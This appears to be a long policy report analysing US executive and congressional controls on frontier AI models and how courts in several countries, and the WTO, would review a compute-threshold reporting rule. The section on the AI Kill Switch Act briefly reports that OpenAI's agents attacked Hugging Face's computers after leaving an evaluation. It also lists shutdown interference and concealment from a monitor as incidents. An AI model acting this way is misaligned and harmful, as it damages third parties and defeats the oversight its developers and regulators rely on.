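Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system and notes that the public still doesn't know which models the framework covers or who may see it. Conner makes the argument at greater length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress. No single step created a licence, but companies saw what happened to Anthropic. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request,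 which its chief executive called "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

The government finalised the framework in August but did not publish it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports. In early November it also refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. There may be good reasons to keep a test of hacking ability secret, since a developer could train its model to score low, but they do not explain why the public cannot know who decides, how long a decision takes or how to appeal. If the framework were a formal licence, it would fail the Canal Satélite requirement that companies know the criteria in advance, although the developers taking part may know more than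 the public. If releasing a model is speech, the framework would also have the same defect as the Ohio mayor's permit.

A US court could treat even a "voluntary" scheme as a prior restraint. In Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963), a Rhode Island commission told book distributors which titles it found objectionable. It could not ban a book, but its notices mentioned possible prosecution, and police officers visited distributors to ask what they had done in response. The Supreme Court held that this was a prior restraint. A developer that delayed a release could argue that the events of 12 June made any later request a threat. It would have to prove that officials coerced it, but OpenAI described its own delay as a short-term step while it worked with the government on a repeatable process. Four days before the Anthropic letter, Heath (2026) warned in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that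 the executive order relied on broad discretion and sought to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

### Bills in Congress

Some members of Congress want to replace this improvised power with a statutory one. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large developers to be able to shut their models down. It would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power. A Democrat and a Republican introduced the bill in July, and it was in committee in August, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*. It will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

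The bill announced in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of an incident, from suspending an account to a full shutdown. The secretary must first determine that an incident has occurred, which makes the power narrower than the press release's description of a power over systems that can cause catastrophic harm. Incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, interference with a shutdown, and a model concealing what it is doing from a monitor.

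The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so OpenAI could argue that the bill would not have allowed a shutdown order even after this attack. The secretary could answer that the agents left the test when they reached another company's computers. Congress could settle the point by limiting the exclusion to incidents that stay inside the test environment.

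A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary would have five days to answer. If the secretary didn't answer, the request would count as refused, and the order would stay in force throughout. The company could also go to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule. Disobeying the order could cost $20 million a day, so the smallest company covered could lose a year's AI revenue in 25 days. Few companies would risk disobeying while they waited for a judgment.

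The power would still be easier to defend than the export directive, because it responds to an incident instead of requiring permission in advance, and it guarantees access to a court. The word "proportionate" would also give US judges a test they rarely have. A developer could argue that slowing the model down or disabling one capability would have been enough, and the secretary would have to explain why those steps were not.

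A Senate draft goes further and would let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for the government to have a similar power, based on outside assessments and with protection against favouritism. A clear statute would answer the objection that the government lacks authority. If judges treat release as speech, Congress would also have to include a deadline for each decision and a quick route to court.

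## How would courts in other countries test a frontier-model rule?

Courts in South Korea, Canada, Germany, the United Kingdom and India would probably uphold a modest duty to assess a model's risks and report them to the state. Chinese courts have no power to strike down such a duty. The differences between countries matter more when a rule is badly drafted or goes further than reporting. For example, a Canadian government would have to justify choosing the rule over milder ones, while a British court could not annul an Act of Parliament however excessive it was. World trade law has its own necessity test, but only governments can invoke it, and it probably does not apply to most frontier models.

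To compare these courts, suppose each country adopts the same rule. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP must assess whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe and send the results confidentially to a ministry. Compliance costs each developer about $2 million a year.

### South Korea already has a rule like this

Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system for handling safety incidents, and submit the results to the science minister. The government's decree sets the compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The AI must also use state-of-the-art technology and risk broad and serious effects on life, physical safety and basic rights, according to the software industry group BSA's comments to the ministry, *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026). These extra conditions make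 the rule easier to defend than the EU's threshold, because a developer whose model has become outdated can argue that the duty no longer applies.

Article 37(2) of the South Korean constitution allows a law to restrict rights only when necessary for national security, public order or public welfare. The Constitutional Court derives a ban on excessive restriction from this article and applies the four steps of the German test. A developer challenging a frontier-model rule would rely mainly on its freedom of occupation.

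The Court is lenient with economic laws. In 2002 it upheld a rule that brought every medical institution into the national health insurance system, explaining that for such laws it checks only whether lawmakers' predictions are clearly refutable or markedly wrong. In 2021 it upheld a law that had ended the main service of Tada, a company that offered rides in rented vans with drivers. A report that costs $2 million a year is a much smaller burden than losing a business model.

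The Court was stricter in 2012, when it unanimously struck down a law that made websites with more than 100,000 daily visitors verify the identity of anyone who posted a comment. The authorities had other ways to trace offenders, and nothing showed that illegal posts had fallen significantly. That law restricted the speech of millions, whereas Article 32 mainly burdens a few companies. But the case suggests that the government should collect evidence that the reports required under Article 32 prevent harm.

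*통합적 접근의 명암* (김 and 오마르, 2025), a report for the American think tank ITIF, argues that duties based on compute thresholds add paperwork without making companies more accountable. A court would probably reject this challenge to the duties' suitability, because the ministry can hardly act on a danger it has not heard about.

#### The draft incident rules

A developer would have better arguments against the ministry's draft notice on carrying out Article 32. The draft requires a first report within 24 hours of learning of an incident. Two more reports are due after the first, one within seven days on the initial response and a final one within 15 days on causes, damage and prevention. BSA objects that California and the EU generally allow much longer for the first report, and that nobody can properly investigate a complex failure in 15 days. The first objection is weak if the first report only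 has to state that something happened. The second is stronger, because a preliminary report with a later update would inform the ministry just as quickly.

The draft also defines an incident partly by harm to basic rights, which in South Korea include equality, privacy and reputation. A chatbot's false statement about someone might therefore count as an incident. BSA warns that companies could avoid reporting by assessing fewer risks, which would defeat the purpose of the law. A court could reduce the problem by reading the definition narrowly.

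Fine-tuning creates another difficulty. Suppose one company trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP and a second company adds 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which brings the total to 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP and takes the model over the threshold. If the change counts as substantial and the model meets the other two conditions, the second company must assess risks from the whole life of the model, although it did only 6 percent of the training and may know little about the original data. The first company has no duties under Article 32. BSA's proposal would limit the second company's duty to the risks that company creates. This is less burdensome, but it would leave the other risks unassessed unless the first company also had to help. A court comparing the two rules would have to consider that gap.

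The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that a system can fall under both Article 32 and the rules for "high-impact" uses such as health care. Its developer could then argue, as European banks do about the EU AI Act, that it should not have to document the same risk twice.

#### Low fines and no known challenge

The fines are small. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), companies can be fined up to 30 million won if they fail to tell users about AI, do not appoint a required local representative, disobey a corrective order or refuse an inspection. For a company with revenue of 1 trillion won, the maximum fine is 0.003 percent of revenue. A developer that neglects its risk assessment would normally receive a corrective order before a fine. The ministry can also order a company to suspend a dangerous service, which would cost the company far more and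 give it a much stronger proportionality argument.

The ministry has also set a grace period of at least one year for fines and most investigations, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide. It makes an exception for serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* calls the grace period "multi-year", but the ministry has committed only to the one-year minimum.

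This gives developers little reason to sue, and no constitutional complaint against the AI Basic Act appears to have become public by early December 2026. In July the Constitutional Court dismissed a complaint about a law on false information online without considering the merits (홍 (2026), in *헌재, 가짜뉴스법 헌법소원 각하*), so that decision does not show how the judges would treat the AI Basic Act.

Companies may also prefer to wait for amendments. Between 22 June and 3 August, members of parliament introduced nine bills to change the Act, including one that would let the state designate and manage high-risk models (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). A ministry group is also drafting changes (이, 2026, *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다*). In November the national AI strategy committee decided to amend the Act and other existing laws before writing new ones (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존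 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). BSA expects the ministry's review to consider whether compute is still the right trigger.

### Canada looks for a milder rule

A Canadian court could reject the developer's case before considering proportionality. The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms does not protect property or the freedom to run a business, so the developer could not base a challenge on the $2 million annual cost alone. It would probably claim instead that the rule compels it to speak.

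The nearest precedent is Slaight Communications v. Davidson (1989). An adjudicator had ordered a radio station to give an unfairly dismissed salesman a reference letter stating facts about his results. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the order restricted the station's expression but was justified. A confidential report on a model's test results is similar, though a forecast of catastrophe involves more opinion than a sales figure.

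Once the developer proves that the rule restricts a right, the government must justify the restriction under the Oakes test. Laws that fail usually fail at the necessity step, which Canadian lawyers call minimal impairment. In RJR-MacDonald v. Canada (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a near-total ban on tobacco advertising by five votes to four. The government had not shown that a partial ban would work less well, and it had refused to disclose its own studies of the alternatives. Parliament then passed a narrower law, which the Court upheld unanimously in 2007.

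Canadian judges accept a law that falls within a range of reasonable options, even if it is not the mildest rule imaginable. In Alberta v. Hutterian Brethren (2009), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld compulsory photographs on driving licences despite a religious objection. Licences without photographs would have made identity fraud easier, so the Court did not consider them an equally good alternative and decided the case at the balancing step.

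The requirement to file a confidential AI report would probably pass proportionality review. If Parliament made developers publish the whole assessment, the government would have to explain why a confidential report with a public summary would not be enough. Unlike EU lawmakers, the government could rely on evidence that appeared after the vote, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

If a court found that the rule violated certain Charter rights, including freedom of expression, Parliament or a province could still keep it in force for renewable five-year periods by invoking the Charter's "notwithstanding clause". The question is hypothetical for now because Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed in January 2025.

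### Germany and rules that come from Brussels

A German court would almost certainly uphold the reporting duty. Under the pharmacy ruling of 1958, it would classify the duty as a rule about how developers practise their occupation, which is the easiest kind to justify. The Federal Constitutional Court also gives lawmakers leeway in predicting the effects of an economic law, provided they have used the available information and reached a defensible view.

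The German court often decides cases at the balancing step, which the EU's Court of Justice tends to leave out. This makes little difference for a rule requiring a $2 million report. It could matter for a rule requiring a developer to stop training for six months, because the German court would ask openly whether the added safety justified the loss.

In Germany, a citizen could also complain that an AI rule is too weak, because the constitution requires the state to protect life. In its 1978 Kalkar decision on a new type of nuclear reactor, the Federal Constitutional Court held that the law need not exclude every conceivable risk, but that lawmakers may have to revisit their decision if the facts change. Judges usually find a breach of the duty to protect only when the state has done nothing or its measures are plainly inadequate. A claim that Germany should have chosen a threshold of 10^25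 FLOP instead of 10^26 would therefore fail.

A German court may never hear a challenge to a frontier-model rule, because the EU AI Act already governs general-purpose models and gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce those rules. The Court of Justice held in Foto-Frost (1987) that national courts cannot declare an EU law invalid, so a German judge who doubts that the Act's compute threshold is valid must refer the question to that court.

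The Federal Constitutional Court makes a similar distinction. It mainly applies German constitutional rights where EU law leaves member states a choice. In 2010, it struck down Germany's law on storing telephone records because of choices that the underlying EU directive had left to Germany, such as how to secure the data. The directive stayed in force until the Court of Justice annulled it four years later. Under a 2019 ruling, the German court applies the EU Charter to what German authorities do where EU law settles the matter completely.

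The one exception came in May 2020, when the German court refused to follow a Court of Justice ruling on the European Central Bank's purchases of government bonds. It objected that the Court of Justice had not properly checked whether the bank had weighed the economic side effects of the purchases, and it called the ruling's reasoning on proportionality incomprehensible. The dispute ended after the bank explained its reasoning. A developer could cite the case if the Court of Justice upheld an AI rule without any balancing. But German judges intervene only when an EU body has obviously and seriously exceeded its powers, and a requirement to write a risk report is unlikely to meet that test.

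### Two levels of review in the United Kingdom

British courts apply a full proportionality test when a measure restricts a right under the Human Rights Act. The leading case is Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (2013). In 2009 the Treasury barred British financial companies from dealing with an Iranian bank because it feared the bank was helping to finance Iran's nuclear programme. The Supreme Court quashed the order by five votes to four because the Treasury could not adequately explain why it had singled out this bank when other Iranian banks posed the same risk.

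A rule that covers every developer training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP avoids that defect. An order against one developer might not, if its rivals sell equally dangerous models. Anthropic could have raised this objection to the US export directive in a London court if, as the company said, other public models could find the same flaws.

The developer would first have to show that the reporting rule affects a protected right. The Act protects existing possessions, which can include a company's goodwill, but not future profits or a general freedom to do business. If the developer cannot show an effect on its property or expression, judges will ask only whether the decision was rational. Under this test, called Wednesbury after a 1948 case, a decision fails if no reasonable authority could have made it. The Supreme Court declined to replace the test with proportionality in Keyu (2015),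 but left the question open for a larger panel.

The form of the rule matters even more. A court can quash a rule that a minister makes in regulations, but if Parliament puts the same words in an Act, the court can only declare the Act incompatible with human rights. The rule then stays in force until Parliament or a minister changes it.

### India requires a law first

In Puttaswamy v. Union of India (2017), nine judges of the Indian Supreme Court recognised a constitutional right to privacy and held that any restriction on it needs a basis in law, a legitimate aim and proportionate means. The following year the Court applied this test to Aadhaar, the national identity system based on fingerprints and iris scans. The Court let the state require Aadhaar for welfare payments but struck down the duty to link it to bank accounts, because the duty treated every account holder as a possible money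 launderer.

Modern Dental College v. Madhya Pradesh (2016) would be more relevant to AI developers because it concerned the freedom to practise a profession. India's Supreme Court applied the four-step proportionality test and upheld state control over admissions and fees at private medical colleges. Judges who accept control over fees are likely to accept the lighter burden of requiring an AI company to submit a report.

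The need for a basis in law could cause more trouble. On 1 March 2024 the Indian IT ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get explicit government permission before offering unreliable or under-tested AI models to users in India. It withdrew the requirement two weeks later after criticism from the industry. If the ministry had enforced it, a developer could have argued that an advisory is not a law, and if the court agreed, it would not have needed to assess proportionality. A 10^26 FLOP rule should therefore come from Parliament, or from a ministry that Parliament has clearly authorised to make it.

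The Bombay High Court's ruling in Kunal Kamra v. Union of India shows how a vague rule can fail. The government had amended its IT rules so that a fact-check unit could label online statements about the central government's business "fake or false or misleading". Platforms that did not make reasonable efforts against such statements risked losing their legal immunity for what users post. Two judges disagreed, and a third broke the tie in September 2024 in favour of Kamra, a comedian who had challenged the rule. The court held that the rule violated the rights to equality, free speech and carrying on a business, went beyond the statute behind it, and was disproportionate.

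The government had made itself the judge of statements about its own work. A ministry that reads developers' reports on bioweapons would not be doing that. But a power to punish developers for "misleading" risk assessments, without defining the word, would be vague in the way that troubled the court. A duty to report specified tests and their results would be much safer legally.

### China reviews the decision and leaves the law alone

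China's 2023 rules on generative AI depend on a service's influence, and the country has no general duty that begins at 10^26 FLOP. Providers of services open to the public that could shape opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the state. Regulators test how a model responds, including to political questions, before they complete the filing, so the procedure works much like a licence.

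Chinese courts cannot strike down statutes. The power to interpret the constitution belongs to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the country's legislature. Courts also cannot annul ministerial rules, such as those on generative AI, but they may decline to apply a rule that conflicts with a higher law.

The company can still sue over a decision that affects it, such as a fine. The agency must prove that its decision was lawful, and judges can overturn it if it is "obviously inappropriate". In the Huifeng case (1999), the Supreme People's Court used reasoning close to the German test. Planners in Harbin had ordered a company to demolish much of a building that blocked the view of a protected street. The judges reduced the area to be demolished because the order went further than necessary.

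A large fine for a late AI filing could fail for the same reason. Even then, the filing duty would remain, and few companies would want to sue the regulator whose approval they need for their next model.

### Could trade law reach AI safety rules?

The World Trade Organization (WTO) applies a necessity test to technical regulations. Article 2.2 of its Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade forbids rules that are "more trade-restrictive than necessary" to achieve a legitimate objective, taking into account the risks of not achieving it. Legitimate objectives include national security and human safety.

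Only a member government can bring a claim, so a developer would have to persuade its own government to act. That government must normally identify an alternative that restricts trade less, contributes at least as much to the aim and is reasonably available. The test has no separate balancing step, but it considers how serious the harm would be if the measure failed. A possible catastrophe would therefore make it harder to argue for a weaker rule.

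Such claims rarely succeed. Honduras and the Dominican Republic challenged Australia's plain packaging rules for tobacco, arguing that Australia could have used higher taxes and a higher minimum age for buyers, among other measures, instead of plain packaging. The WTO's Appellate Body rejected their case in 2020, partly because they had not shown that these alternatives would restrict trade less while doing as much for public health.

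The AI reporting rule might not fall under the agreement. Article 2.2 covers rules about the characteristics of products or how companies make them. AI inside an imported lift or surgical robot is part of a product, and the EU notified its draft AI Act to the WTO under this agreement in 2021. But most people use frontier models over the internet, which looks like a service. Services fall under a separate WTO agreement, whose limits on domestic rules are weaker and depend largely on which sectors each country has agreed to open. A duty to send a ministry an assessment also doesn't specify what characteristics the model must have.

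A country that loses a WTO case over its rule should change the rule, but the WTO cannot annul it. If the country refuses, the winning government may seek permission to retaliate with trade restrictions. The losing country can also block the case by appealing, because the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear new appeals since December 2019. Some countries have agreed to use arbitration instead.

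Direct pressure may therefore matter more than litigation. In a joint statement with the US in November 2025, South Korea promised that its digital laws would not discriminate against American companies or create unnecessary barriers for them. The US could cite that promise to oppose a 24-hour reporting deadline without having to prove a case.

### How the tests compare

| Jurisdiction | Who has to prove what | Step that usually decides | Deference on an AI reporting rule | What happens if the challenger wins |
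|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | For economic laws, the challenger must in effect show a clear error | Necessity | High | The Constitutional Court annuls the provision, or gives parliament a deadline to change it |
| Canada | The challenger proves a restriction, then the government justifies it | Necessity (minimal impairment) | Moderate | The court strikes down the provision, sometimes after a delay, but lawmakers can override some rights |
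| Germany | Lawmakers need a defensible factual basis | Balancing | High | The Constitutional Court annuls a German law or orders a change; only the EU's Court of Justice can annul an EU law |
| United Kingdom | The government justifies a restriction of a human right; otherwise the challenger proves irrationality | Necessity or balancing in rights cases | High | The court can quash regulations but can only declare an Act incompatible with human rights |
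| India | The state justifies a restriction once the challenger shows one | Basis in law, then necessity | Moderate to high | The court strikes down the law or rule |
| China | The agency proves that its decision was lawful | Legality of the decision | Very high | The court can annul or sometimes change the decision, but the law stays |
| WTO | The complaining government proves that a milder alternative exists | Necessity | Moderate | The losing country should change the rule or face retaliation |

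## Who can bring a challenge, and what happens to the rule meanwhile?

In the EU, companies can almost never sue against the AI Act itself. They usually have to wait for a decision that applies it to them, and obey that decision while the case runs. A final judgment usually takes three or four years. In the US, a company can sue before a law takes effect and may get a first ruling within about two months. Many disputes end without a judgment because the state changes its law or the companies find it cheaper to comply.

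### Suing against an EU law

Anyone who wants the EU courts to annul a law must sue within two months. For a published law, the courts' rules add 14 days and then another ten. The EU published the original AI Act on 12 July 2024, so the deadline passed in early October. An amendment creates a new right to sue, but only over the provisions it changes and any others that form a whole with them. The European Parliament and Council adopted the Digital Omnibus on 8 July 2026, and the deadline for challenging it passed in October.

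Governments can sue without showing that a law harms them, as seven did over the lorry rules. A company must show that the law concerns it directly and individually. Since Plaumann (1963), "individually" has meant that something sets the company apart from everyone else, as if the law had named it. The AI Act's duties for systemic-risk models may affect only about a dozen developers, but they will also apply to any other company that trains a large enough model, so none of these developers is likely to pass the test.

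In February 2026, the General Court dismissed challenges by the drug and cosmetics industries to a directive that makes them help pay for wastewater treatment. It did so because the directive does not name or directly target them (Renewable Matter), and it never considered whether the directive was proportionate. A trade association that had asked to join one of the cases expects the courts to examine proportionality in Poland's separate action (AESGP's *The General Court's procedural decision does not resolve the UWWTD's fundamental flaws* (2026)). An AI developer that objects to a new EU law therefore has good reason to look for a government willing to sue.

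Companies can more easily challenge rules the Commission makes under a law. They can sue if the rule affects them directly and no further decision is needed to apply it. If the Commission lowered the compute threshold by delegated act, a developer newly above it could probably sue at once. The Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, however, do not bind companies, and the courts normally refuse to annul such guidelines.

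No action to annul the AI Act or its guidelines seems to have become public by early December 2026, but the EU publishes official notices some time after a case begins. EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) appeared 11 weeks after that date, so notice of a challenge to the Omnibus filed in mid-October might not appear until January.

### Attacking the law through a decision

A company that misses the deadline for challenging a rule can still challenge a decision addressed to it and raise a plea of illegality against the rule behind that decision, as Amazon did. It must sue within two months and ten days of receiving the decision, however old the rule is. If it wins, the court annuls the decision and refuses to apply the rule in that case. The rule formally remains in force, though the Commission would find it hard to apply to anyone else.

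AI developers may have to wait for a decision they can challenge. The Commission designates each very large platform individually, but the duties for a model above the compute threshold begin automatically. A developer can obtain a decision by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission does not reply, the developer can formally call on it to act and, after two more months, sue it for failing to act.

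A fine is also a decision, so the company fined can challenge it. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, and X.AI Holdings, then its parent company, sued in February 2026. According to the notice published by EUR-Lex, the company makes eight arguments, including that the Commission breached proportionality and the freedom to conduct a business. It argues that the Commission misread the Act, held the wrong company responsible and followed an unfair procedure, but it does not ask the court to declare the Act itself invalid. A fined AI developer would probably rely on similar arguments, because a court can accept them without overruling lawmakers.

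### Going through a national court

National authorities enforce most of the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. If an authority fined the maker of a CV-ranking tool, the company could ask a national court to refer the question of the Act's validity to the Court of Justice. The Court held in TWD (1994) that a company cannot use this route against an EU decision that it clearly could have challenged directly but did not. For example, a developer that ignores a Commission decision about its model cannot contest that decision years later in a German court.

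Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, knew of only two cases before the EU courts that had invoked the Act's substantive provisions by May 2026. Both came from a district court in Sofia and concern the Act's meaning, not its validity. One is about whether a phone company's customers may learn how an algorithm calculates their bills (EUR-Lex's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025)).

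The other is about an expert witness who used software to prepare a report. It could matter more to challengers, because the Bulgarian judge asks whether a national court is allowed to refer a provision to the Court of Justice before it applies. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* lists it as pending. If the answer is yes, the maker of a CV tool might be able to get the high-risk duties to the Court before they start in December 2027.

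### From a decision to a final judgment

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 the Commission rejects a developer's argument that its model poses no systemic risk. The table shows how long a challenge could take. The average times come from the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the General Court* (2026) and its *Judicial statistics 2025* (2026).

| Step | Date | Basis for the estimate |
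|---|---|---|
| Last day to sue | 11 May 2027 | Two months and ten days |
| Ruling on a request to suspend the decision | October 2027 | A pornography site waited almost five months |
| General Court judgment | April 2029 | Average of 23.4 months |
| Last day to appeal | July 2029 | Two months and ten days |
| Court of Justice judgment | October 2030 | Average of 15.1 months |

The whole process takes about three years and seven months. It could easily take longer, since Amazon waited 28 months for the General Court's judgment alone. A company can ask for a faster procedure, but in 2025 the General Court granted three such requests and refused 11. By October 2030 the developer will probably have retired the model, so the judgment would mainly matter for successor models.

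### Suspending an EU decision

A lawsuit does not suspend the decision it challenges. The developer has to request a suspension separately and meet three conditions. Its case must look reasonably strong at first sight, it must need the suspension urgently to prevent serious and irreparable harm before the judgment, and its interests must outweigh those on the other side, including the public's.

Most companies fail to show urgency because EU judges do not usually treat financial loss as irreparable. A company can normally avoid paying a fine during the case by giving a bank guarantee. Compliance costs count as irreparable only in unusual cases, such as when they threaten the company's survival. A developer would have a stronger case against a duty that cannot be undone once it complies, such as handing over a copy of its model's weights.

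Even a company likely to suffer serious and irreparable harm may not get a rule suspended while its challenge is heard. In September 2023 the president of the General Court suspended Amazon's duty to publish an archive of its advertisements. The vice-president of the Court of Justice reversed the order in March 2024, although he accepted that Amazon was likely to suffer such harm. He gave more weight to the public interest, because a suspension could have delayed the law's aims for years. An AI developer would face the same argument, though the risk cited would probably be a catastrophe rather than misleading advertisements.

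The General Court closed 39 requests for interim relief in 2025. It granted one, about a public contract, and dismissed 28. The other ten ended without a ruling on their merits. The pornography site XNXX lost its request in February of that year (Digital Policy Alert's *NKL Associates lawsuit against the European Commission*).

### Suing before a US law takes effect

A US plaintiff must show that the law injures it or soon will, and that a court order would help. The plaintiff does not have to break the law first. In Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus (2014), the Supreme Court let a group challenge a state law that arguably prohibited what the group wanted to say, because the group faced a credible threat of enforcement. The plaintiff usually sues the official who would enforce the law, such as the state's attorney general.

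This is how xAI could sue California three days before its training-data law took effect, and Minnesota five days before its nudification ban. Companies founded after a federal agency issues a rule can also challenge it. The Supreme Court held in Corner Post (2024) that the usual six-year limit for such suits starts when the rule injures the plaintiff, so a developer founded in 2032 could challenge a rule from 2027.

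To suspend a law during the case, the plaintiff must satisfy four factors, which the Supreme Court set out in Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council (2008):

- It is likely to win.
- It will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order.
- The balance of hardships favours it.
- The order is in the public interest.

The factors resemble the EU's conditions, but the second, irreparable harm, is much easier to meet in free speech cases. Even a short loss of free speech qualifies under Elrod v. Burns (1976). Some courts also accept compliance costs, because a state's immunity usually prevents a company from recovering them later. A company that persuades a judge that a law probably violates free speech has often shown most of what it needs to. US rulings also come faster. xAI waited 65 days for one in California and 39 in Minnesota, while XNXX waited 146 in the EU.

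### The whole law or one duty?

A facial challenge can free every company from a law, but the Moody test, which xAI also faces in Minnesota, makes such a challenge harder to win on free-speech grounds. The Supreme Court sent the Florida and Texas cases back because the lower courts had focused on the biggest social media feeds and had not examined what else the laws covered, such as private messages or payment services. A plaintiff now has to address those applications too.

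A facial challenge to all of SB 53 would have to address incident reports and safety frameworks as well as risk summaries. A developer would have a better chance if it challenged only the duty to publish summaries of its risk assessments. It could also bring a narrower claim, that the duty is invalid as applied to one model, but that claim requires evidence about the company's own assessments, which it may not want to produce in court.

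Trade associations have paid for much of the litigation over social media laws, which lets their members share the cost and avoid publicity. But they are poorly suited to narrow claims, because an association can sue for its members only if the court does not need the individual members to take part. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit refused to let NetChoice bring a narrow claim about personalised feeds, because the judges would have had to examine each member's algorithm. The same could happen to an association whose members test their models in different ways. So far xAI has brought the main free-speech cases against state AI laws itself, rather than through an association.

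### What the executive order can do

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national AI policy. It told the attorney general to set up a group to attack state laws that conflict with that policy, as JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* describes. The Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a memo of 9 January, created the group. Its "sole responsibility" is to challenge such laws, on the grounds that they unconstitutionally regulate trade between states, conflict with existing federal regulations or are otherwise unlawful. (A different Justice Department task force, announced in November 2026, coordinates enforcement against the misuse of AI, according to Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.)

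Under the US Constitution, federal statutes, treaties and the Constitution itself override state law, but an executive order does not. In Medellín v. Texas (2008), the Supreme Court held that a presidential memorandum could not force Texas courts to set aside their procedural rules. A federal agency's regulation can override state law, but only if Congress has authorized the agency to do so. The law firm Baker Botts contrasts the order with the airline deregulation statute, in which Congress barred states from regulating fares and routes. Without such a statute for AI, the government has to sue and persuade a judge.

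There is little public record of the task force's work. When the Justice Department joined xAI's case against Colorado, its announcement did not mention the task force (Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). The Commerce Department was due to publish a list of "onerous" state laws by 11 March (Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*), but had not done so when Jenner & Block wrote. In the Minnesota case, the Justice Department filed only a statement of interest, which lets the government give its views without becoming a party (Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026)).

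The Colorado intervention would be hard to repeat against SB 53. The Justice Department used a provision of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that lets it join equal protection cases of general public importance, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026). SB 53 does not classify people by race or sex, so the department would have to rely on the Commerce Clause, which has been a weak basis since the pork case, or find a federal rule that SB 53 contradicts.

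As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public lawsuit against SB 53. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. If a company followed the timing of xAI's suit in California, it would challenge them in the last days of December.

### Could Congress override the states?

Congress can block state AI laws, which the executive order cannot do. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the bill would also stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. That would probably suspend most of SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, however proportionate they were. A law on how employers use AI might survive, because it does not target development.

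In November 2025, 36 state attorneys general from both parties opposed a federal ban on state AI laws (Weaver and Cease, *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity By The Numbers*). In September 2026, 26 attorneys general asked Congress for a comprehensive federal framework (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026). The two positions are compatible, since a federal law can set a minimum and let states go further. Congress had not passed a general override of state AI laws by early December, and pending bills lapse in January.

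### Laws that change without a judgment

Colorado replaced its law within five weeks of xAI's complaint, before any judge had considered the claims. Legislators already had doubts about the law, but the lawsuit made the old version harder to keep, especially once the federal government had joined. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a federal proposal in July still singled out the repealed law.

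When a case ends in a settlement or repeal, no court rules on which parts of the law were unconstitutional. Other states then have to guess, and a cautious legislature may drop a duty that a court would have upheld.

Most developers have chosen to comply. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft joined an EU task force on carrying out the Code of Practice, which first met in January 2026 (Bertuzzi 2026, *AI model developers see EU launch task force*). Members can influence how the AI Office interprets the rules, which may help them more than a lawsuit they would probably lose.

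Suing may also cost a developer more than it saves. If a lawsuit costs $5 million and has a one in four chance of removing a duty that costs the developer $500,000 a year, the expected saving is $125,000 a year, and the lawsuit would take 40 years to pay for itself. It makes sense only if the developer fears that the duty will expose valuable secrets or lead to stricter laws.

### What the winner gets

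| Remedy | Who benefits | What happens to the law |
|---|---|---|
| EU annulment of a provision | Everyone | The provision is void from the start, unless the court preserves some effects; the rest stands if it works alone |
| EU ruling of invalidity after a national reference | In practice, everyone | Courts and authorities stop applying the invalid part, or the whole law |
| Successful EU plea of illegality | The company that sued | The court annuls the decision but does not formally remove the law |
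| EU interim relief | Usually the company that sued | The decision is suspended, in whole or part, until judgment |
| US preliminary injunction | The plaintiffs, including an association's members | Officials can usually still enforce the law against others |
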